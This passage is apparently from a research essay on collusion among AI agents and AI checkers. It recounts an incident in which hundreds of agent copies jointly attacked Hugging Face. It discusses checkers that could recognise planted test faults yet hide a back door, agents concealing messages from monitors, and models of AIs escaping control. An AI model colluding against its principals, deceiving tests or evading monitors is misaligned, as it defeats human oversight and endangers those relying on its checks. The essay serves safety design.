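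Their common aim was enough for the agents to carry out the attack. If just over 90 percent of the 533 agents joined, about 50 stayed out, and at least one of these recognised the attack as malicious and decided to avoid it. But an agent that stays out does not stop the hundreds that carry on. In Drexler's designs, a single defector can ruin a conspiracy only if it reports what it knows to someone who can act on it. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the agents' intrusion into Hugging Face had ended.

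The details warrant caution because OpenAI chose the dates of the investigation, agreed the questions it would cover, and could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say that no undisclosed redaction was important to their conclusions. They spent six days at the company and could not run the internal model, so they could not test how its copies would have behaved in other circumstances.

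Wijk and colleagues also had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis of about 1,300 transcripts to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and Wijk and colleagues can't rule out that the agents deliberately misled them. The similarity study gives a reason to expect such sympathy, though its judges were marking exam answers, not investigating misconduct. The investigation therefore depended on a model's willingness to report on agents from the same company, including copies of itself.

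### From present agents to a superintelligence

None of this directly tests Yudkowsky's claim, which concerns a designer and a checker that want different things and collude through a commitment the checker can verify. The agents in the Hugging Face incident wanted much the same thing from the start and relied on ordinary messages that others could fake. Their success shows that AI agents will cooperate against their principal when it suits them all, but not that agents with conflicting goals would strike a deal.

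The failures are no more conclusive. Some colluders don't carry out their plans, or compete with each other for the same job, but Yudkowsky would expect this of systems too weak to be dangerous. These failures aren't reassuring, because better models will probably coordinate better on legitimate work too, and the same skill would help them collude.

Much of the clearest collusion in Nakamura and colleagues' experiments also came from agents prompted to pursue their own interests. This shows what colluding agents could do, but not how often agents would choose to collude. The worry is that a superintelligence might have goals nobody gave it, and a prompt is a poor substitute for such a goal. An agent may drop its instructions when they conflict with its training, or follow them only partly, as may be happening in "collusion on paper".

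The evidence also covers a narrow range of models. The Hugging Face incident involved two models from one company, and most of Nakamura and colleagues' teams ran on one model each. The mixed pairs in the Cournot game come closest to two different systems with separate interests, but both firms profited from dividing the market, and neither was assigned to report the other. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly copies of one model, could talk freely once they had found the board, and dealt with each other repeatedly for days. Drexler's account predicts collusion under those conditions, so the incident isn't evidence against his designs, but it doesn't show that they work either.

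The experiment with the replaced reviewer would help to separate correlation from collusion, and researchers could run it on present models. It would be less informative with a superintelligence, because the reviewer has to believe that its partner has really changed, and a very capable reviewer might suspect a test. It could then report the back door during the test and stay silent the next time, so its test result would look the same as an honest reviewer's.

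## How designing for or against collusion changes the safety analysis

Engineers often argue that a system is safe because it has several safeguards, so if one misses a fault, another should catch it. When the safeguards are AI components that check one another, this argument depends on whether the components might act together. Designers can influence this by building the parts to act as one, as in a core with loyal components, or to resist collusion, as Drexler proposes. If they do neither, collusion may emerge unplanned, as it did among the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

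### Five checkers and one fault

Suppose five AI checkers examine a power-grid controller design that contains a dangerous fault, and each has a 0.1 probability of missing it. If their misses are independent, the probability that all five miss it is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001.

Now suppose that a tenth of each checker's misses have a cause that affects all five, such as an error in a textbook they all learned from. Reliability engineers handle this with the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It is perhaps the most common approach across industries, according to Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. The model's β (beta) is the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. If *n* checkers each miss a fault with probability *p*, the probability that they all miss it is about

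β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)ⁿ

The first term covers the common cause, and the second covers separate misses that happen to coincide. With five checkers and β at 0.1, the first term is 0.01 and the second is 0.000006. The total is about 0.01, a thousand times the figure for independent checkers. If the checkers collude to hide the fault, the probability is 1.

| Number of checkers | All miss, if independent | All miss, if a tenth of misses have a common cause | All miss, if they collude |
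|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.018 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.010 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.010 | 1 |

When checkers can fail from a common cause, adding a fourth or fifth checker does almost nothing to prevent a joint miss, while reducing β to 0.01 would make one ten times less likely. Engineers reduce β by looking for coupling factors, which are shared features that expose components to the same cause of failure, such as a common design, software or maintenance crew.

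For industrial safety equipment, a checklist in the standard IEC 61508 gives values of β between 0.5 and 10 percent, depending on the type of component. AI checkers seem to share far more of their failures. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If the five checkers' misses were correlated this strongly, β would be about 59 percent, and all five would miss the fault about 6 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for a single checker.

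That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the beta-factor model assumes that a common cause defeats every checker. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine somewhat older models from seven families on how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. But the beta-factor model, with β fitted to how often two of these judges erred together, would predict about 166 items that all nine got wrong. Many shared causes must therefore mislead only some of the judges.

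Using checkers from different developers may not help much. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, leading models from different developers had about the same error correlation as three models from Google's Gemini family (0.42 against 0.40). The correlation between a leading model and a much weaker open model was only 0.07. A weak checker can therefore be useful where one valid objection is enough to stop a design, because its approval can't override a stronger checker's objection.

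### Why ordinary tests can miss collusion

A shared blind spot can make checkers miss a fault regardless of how serious it is, whereas colluding checkers can choose which faults to hide. Suppose the five checkers examine 1,000 faults, one of which is a back door that would let an AI take control of the grid. With β at 0.1, honest checkers would together miss about ten faults, probably not including the back door. Colluding checkers might report every fault except the back door, which would make them far more dangerous even though they would leave only a tenth as many faults unreported.

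People can measure common-cause failures by planting faults and counting how many get past every checker. Strict targets require many planted faults. For example, to be 95 percent confident that five checkers jointly miss fewer than one fault in 100,000, people would need about 300,000 planted faults with no joint misses. But enough testing will reveal a shared blind spot, provided the planted faults resemble the real ones.

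More tests with planted faults may never reveal collusion. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* describes a hypothetical model, Alex, which understands how people train it. While people are in control, Alex gets the most reward by always appearing safe. If checkers like Alex could recognise the planted faults, they would report them whether or not they intended to hide a real one later, so a perfect test record would be no evidence of whether they would collude.

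A safety analysis therefore needs a separate estimate of the chance that the checkers are colluding. If that chance is *c*, and honest checkers all miss the fault with probability 0.01, the total chance of missing it is *c* + 0.01(1 − *c*). A 1 percent chance of collusion roughly doubles the risk. Once *c* is above about 9 percent, the five checkers are worse than a single checker that is known to be honest but misses a tenth of all faults. Adding more checkers of the same kind does not help unless it lowers *c*.

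Engineers can estimate β from records of past failures. No comparable records exist for *c*, so designers have to infer it from what the components could gain by colluding, how well they can predict one another, and what would happen to one that reported the others.

### What each design requires people to trust

The three designs differ in where a mistake would do the most damage, so they also call for different evidence.

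| | Parts built to act together | Parts that may come to collude | Parts built to resist collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What people must trust** | The core's goals and whoever directs it | That the parts will not find both a reason and a way to collude | The barriers and incentives, and whoever maintains them |
| **What one failure can cause** | Every part works towards the wrong goal | One recruiter or open channel draws in many others | Limited damage if another part reports it, but a broken barrier can let all the parts collude |
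| **What would justify trust** | Evidence about the core's goals, and outside limits on its power | Tests of the whole group, repeated whenever it changes | Realistic attempts to make the parts collude, which they refuse and report |

Parts designed neither for nor against collusion are the easiest to misjudge. A company may add AI reviewers because they improve the work, without asking whether they would cover for one another, and then count each reviewer as a safeguard. Test results for such a group also go out of date, because a new model, a longer memory or an unnoticed way to exchange messages can change what the group does even if each member passed its own test. OpenAI meant to keep its agents isolated, so any safety case that relied on their isolation would have failed once the message board existed. A cautious designer would count all copies of one model as a single checker until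 there is good evidence that they would report one another.

### The case for and against deliberate unity

Internal checks are still useful when the parts serve one core. Sumner's reviewers caught real bugs, and a core's reviewers would do the same. But they would judge the work by what the core wants. If the core has a dangerous goal, loyal reviewers will approve work that serves it well, so people can't count their approval as a separate safeguard against that goal.

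People must therefore be able to trust the core's goals and whoever gives it orders. Someone who stole the right credentials could command every part at once. Some soldiers may refuse a general's order to stage a coup, but components built to obey the core would not refuse a person who had captured it.

There are still good reasons to build a system this way. One is that developers have only one set of goals to get right. Suppose each separately built system has an independent 5 percent chance of ending up with dangerous goals, and one dangerous system is enough to cause a disaster. The risk is then 5 percent with one system and about 23 percent with five.

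Unity also avoids conflict between the parts, which would otherwise have to bargain and might withhold information from one another. Bostrom makes a similar argument about the whole world when he says that a singleton could stop arms races. When agents from several companies cause harm together, it may be hard to tell whether the fault lies with the developer of a model, the company that adapted it or the operator of the platform where the agents met. A system with one core and one owner largely avoids this difficulty, although clear responsibility is of little use after an irreversible disaster.

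The main argument against unity is that nothing inside the system can correct the core. Suppose there were five separate systems, each able to prevent the others from causing a disaster. A disaster would then happen only if all five had dangerous goals. If each had a 5 percent chance of this, independently of the others, the probability of disaster would be about 3 in 10 million, compared with 5 percent for the unified system. Bostrom says of a singleton that "all the eggs are in one basket". He adds that trying to create one by force could be dangerous in itself if opponents had significant power.

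A similar danger can arise without a core. *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* argues that if advanced AIs are very similar, whether the first one has the right goals will probably determine whether later ones do. A thousand separate companies running copies of one model would then share the main risk of a unified system, but without its clear line of responsibility.

Since agreement among the parts proves nothing about the core, people would need direct evidence of the core's goals, which is hard to get from a neural network. They could also limit what the core can do, for example by capping its spending, requiring a person's signature for certain actions, or having a system outside its control inspect its plans. An outside inspector helps only if it doesn't collude with the core, so even a deliberately unified system needs some protection against collusion with the systems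 that inspect it.

### Measures from human institutions

People have long tried to prevent collusion among themselves. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, sort the methods into five classes: sanctions, leniency for informers, monitoring, market design and governance. They suggest a counterpart of each for AI agents but did not test these suggestions.

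Sanctions make collusion less profitable. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion for coordinating their prices. Designers could penalise AI agents for colluding by reducing their reward during training, taking away their tools or excluding them from the system.

A sanction deters an agent only if the agent expects to bear it. A truck maker can't easily become a different company, but a developer can slightly change a penalised model and release it under a new name with a clean record. A more serious problem is that punishment comes after detection. A fine can deter firms that plan to overcharge their customers for years, but AIs that expect their plan to put them beyond anyone's control need to consider only the penalty they would face if it failed.

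In the market experiment by Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, the enforced rulebook greatly reduced severe collusion, but the threat of a fine often did not stop firms from doing what the rulebook penalised. Firms drew at least one warning or penalty in 81 of the 90 runs, and the controlling program imposed 427 fines in all. The experiment avoided the problems of attribution and identity because there were only two firms, everyone could see what each produced, and neither could return under another name.

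Leniency programmes set colluders against one another by sparing the first to confess. The truck maker MAN revealed a cartel it belonged to and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. The police in the prisoner's dilemma use the same method. A platform for AI agents could grant immunity to the first agent that reports collusion, or run informers that earn rewards only by exposing it.

Idowu and colleagues describe a version that Banerjee proposed in 2023 for pricing programs. An authority promises to protect the revenue of the first program to lower its price if the others retaliate by lowering theirs. Each program then has a reason to lower its price first, because the others can no longer punish it. If they all respond by returning to competitive prices, the authority never has to pay.

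Agents can exploit rewards for reporting collusion. An agent might falsely accuse a rival, or two agents might take turns colluding and reporting each other to collect the reward. An AI's account of its own reasoning may also be impossible to verify, whereas human informers can hand over letters and emails. And agents may have learned a profitable pattern of collusion during training without representing it as an agreement, in which case they would have no agreement to report.

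Monitoring for collusion should in some ways be easier with AI agents than with companies. Electricity regulators screen bids and prices for suspicious patterns and investigate the cases they flag, whereas the operator of an AI system can record every message, action and change to memory. Auditors could also replay an episode without the messages to see whether the agents still coordinate, which nobody can do with a human cartel.

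However, the recordings don't establish who was responsible. Two models with similar training may behave alike without colluding, and even when they do collude, auditors may be unable to tell which agent or which part of its training caused it. Agents can also hide messages in ordinary-looking text and may learn which patterns the monitor checks for. Idowu and colleagues recommend random audits so that agents can't predict them.

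Market design can make collusion harder to sustain. In a sealed-bid auction, a cartel member can undercut the agreed price and win before the others notice. New competitors can have a similar effect. Three French mobile operators had avoided offering cheap brands but introduced them after Free Mobile entered the market in 2012.

Designers could hide agents' moves from one another, delay feedback, change which agents work together and regularly bring in new ones. These measures seem to carry over best to AI agents, since they don't require anyone to identify or punish a culprit. Using different models is a less certain remedy. Idowu and colleagues cite an experiment in which it reduced collusion, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found no reliable effect. Without rules, pairs of firms running on different models had an average severity score of 3.2, compared with 3.0 for pairs running on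 the same model.

Governance covers the procedures around a decision. For example, bidders for public contracts may have to sign a certificate saying that they set their price alone. This is useful because a false statement is easier to prosecute than a secret agreement, but an AI's signature doesn't provide that advantage unless a person or company is accountable for it. Regulators also rotate staff so that nobody becomes too close to the companies they supervise. Rotation works only if the replacement differs in some relevant way, and another copy of the same model may not. Most of the overseers would also have to be AIs, which might collude with the agents they oversee.

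Some of these measures also conflict. Changing the agents' names makes it harder for them to form partnerships, but sanctions and reputations require stable identities. The overseer could solve this by keeping a private record of which agent has which name. A ban on free communication could stop an agent from reporting a scheme, so each agent needs a direct channel to the overseer that the others can't use or watch.

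### What resistance costs

Most of these measures also make honest cooperation harder. Suppose five checkers must examine a 500-page design. If they divide it between them, each reads 100 pages and they finish in a fifth of the time. But only one checker then looks for each fault, so the probability of missing it is 0.1. To get the benefit of five independent checks, all five have to read all 500 pages, and they can't save time by sharing their findings as they go.

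Varied components can also misunderstand one another. A driving system trained to move right for an ambulance and one trained to move left could together block the road, although either convention would work if both followed it. And if agents are penalized whenever they appear to coordinate, they may stop giving each other warnings that everyone would want shared.

Requiring several independent checks only where a mistake would be serious limits the extra work. If 2 percent of the changes to a program can affect safety, checking those five times and the rest once takes only 8 percent more work than checking everything once. But some component has to decide which changes can affect safety, and a designer that wanted to hide a back door would try to make it look like a routine change. The component that sorts the changes therefore needs as much protection against collusion as the checkers do.

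### When adding AIs lowers the risk

More AIs don't always make people safer, which makes the drawbacks harder to accept. *“Redundant” AI alignment* presents a simple mathematical model of when they do. In the model, each of *n* AIs has some level of capability and acts for a different person. Any of them may go out of control, causing a catastrophe if the others can't shut it down. Whether they can depends on how much strength they can combine.

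If the AIs can't combine their strength, the catastrophe happens exactly when the most capable one goes out of control, so adding weaker AIs makes no difference. But the strongest of 200 AIs is likely to be stronger than the strongest of ten, so the larger group is more dangerous if more capable AIs are more likely to go wrong.

Having more AIs helps a great deal if the others can add their capabilities together perfectly against one that goes out of control. Suppose capabilities are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, and each AI has a 5 percent chance of going out of control. With three or more AIs, the chance that the strongest can match all the others combined is 1 divided by (*n* − 1) factorial, or one in 362,880 for ten AIs.

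The model also allows either side to have an advantage. An AI planning to escape can conceal its intentions and choose its moment, so the others may need several times its strength to stop it. In the extreme case, any AI that goes out of control escapes, so each additional AI only adds another chance of catastrophe.

| Number of AIs | Only the strongest counts | The others pool their strength perfectly | Any AI that goes wrong escapes |
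|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 5% | 2.5% | 14% |
| 10 | 5% | About 1 in 7 million | 40% |

Between these extremes, adding AIs can raise the risk at first and then lower it. Suppose all the AIs are equally capable, but they work together so inefficiently that 25 helpers have only the strength of five AIs, and 100 have the strength of ten. Suppose also that stopping an AI that has gone out of control takes more than five times its strength. With 26 AIs, at most 25 can help stop any one of them, which is not quite enough, and the chance that at least one goes wrong and escapes is 74 percent. With 27 AIs, the others can stop any single escape, and the risk in the model falls to zero.

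*“Redundant” AI alignment* also reports simulations that combine guesses about how well AIs work together, how often they go wrong and how large an advantage an escaping AI has. When capabilities are fairly close, the risk of catastrophe with ten AIs is at most 15 percent in 95 percent of cases, and with 200 AIs it is very likely to be 1 percent or less. Later, if each improvement multiplies an AI's capability, the strongest AIs pull far ahead of the rest, and risks above 10 percent are quite likely even with 200 AIs. By this reasoning, redundancy is most useful early on and may lose its value quickly.

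The model assumes that the AIs go wrong independently, the same assumption that failed for the five checkers. Suppose a tenth of the 5 percent risk comes from a flaw that all the AIs share. Then there is a 0.5 percent chance that they all go out of control together, with none left to stop them. For ten AIs that pool their strength perfectly, this raises the risk from one in several million to one in 200, and adding more AIs with the same flaw can't reduce it.

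The model also counts every other AI as a helper, including any that have gone wrong and might prefer to help the one escaping. This assumption matters little if the AIs go wrong independently. Among ten equally strong AIs, six or more would go wrong only about 3 times in a million, so an alliance of rogue AIs would almost never outmatch the rest. The assumption matters much more if one AI can recruit others that would have behaved well on their own. Over 90 percent of the agents active on the message board during the attack on Hugging Face joined in.
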